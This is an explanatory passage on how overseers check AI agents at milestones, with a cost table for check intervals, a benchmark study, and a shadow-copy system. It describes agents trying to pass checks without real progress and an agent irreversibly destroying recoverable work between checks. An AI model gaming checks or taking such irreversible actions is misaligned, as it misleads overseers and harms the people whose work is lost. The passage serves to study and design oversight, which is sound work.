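In the most permissive arrangement, the overseer checks results only at milestones and leaves the agent alone between them. This allows every detour that starts and ends between two checks, including detours that nobody foresaw and the agent can't explain. But a setback that is unfinished at a milestone will look like a failure, as the improvement programme did to the manager who reviewed output every quarter.

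The distance between milestones is a step size, and a simple calculation shows the tradeoff in choosing it. Suppose each action has a 1 in 200 chance of going wrong, a check takes as much work as two actions, and after a failed check the agent repeats everything since the last milestone.

| Actions between checks | Cost of checking, per action | Cost of repeated work, per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
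| 5 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30 | 6.7% | 15% | 21.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 50% | 52% |

Checking every 20 actions wastes the least work, but checking every 30 wastes hardly any more. If a useful detour takes 30 actions, the overseer should move the milestone to the end of the detour. Waiting for 100 actions would waste far more. The table includes only wasted work. If a single action could do irreversible harm, this arrangement isn't safe on its own, however often the overseer checks.

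Milestone checks are common in tests of AI agents. Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies, all of which used them. Each task had between 5 and 12 hidden requirements, and the agent decided when to submit its work. A program checked the requirements in order and reported the first one that failed. A run ended after five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. Without a veto or restore points, seven models each completed between 28% and 73% of the tasks. Because these were test environments, mistakes between submissions harmed nobody.

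In one of the tasks, several colleagues' unfinished work has disappeared from a code repository and survives only in hidden leftover data. Someone has also put passwords into the repository's history, and removing them for good means deleting that data. An agent that removes the passwords before recovering the work will destroy it permanently. The next milestone check will detect the loss, but too late to prevent it.

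An agent judged by milestones may also try to pass the check without making real progress. Zhuang and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the list of requirements and using a program to inspect the final files, so nothing the agent said could help it pass. An overseer who judges an essay or a business plan has no such program.

These arrangements work better together, because one project can contain both reversible and irreversible steps. In the software rewrite, the agent can replace the old module in a copy of the program, and the overseer checks only that all 100 tests pass at the end, however many fail on the way. Deleting the old module and its data from the live system is a separate step that needs approval beforehand. Cordon, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, separates the two kinds of step similarly. The agent works on a shadow copy, and the system holds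 its messages and other outward effects in an outbox until it has checked the work as a whole.
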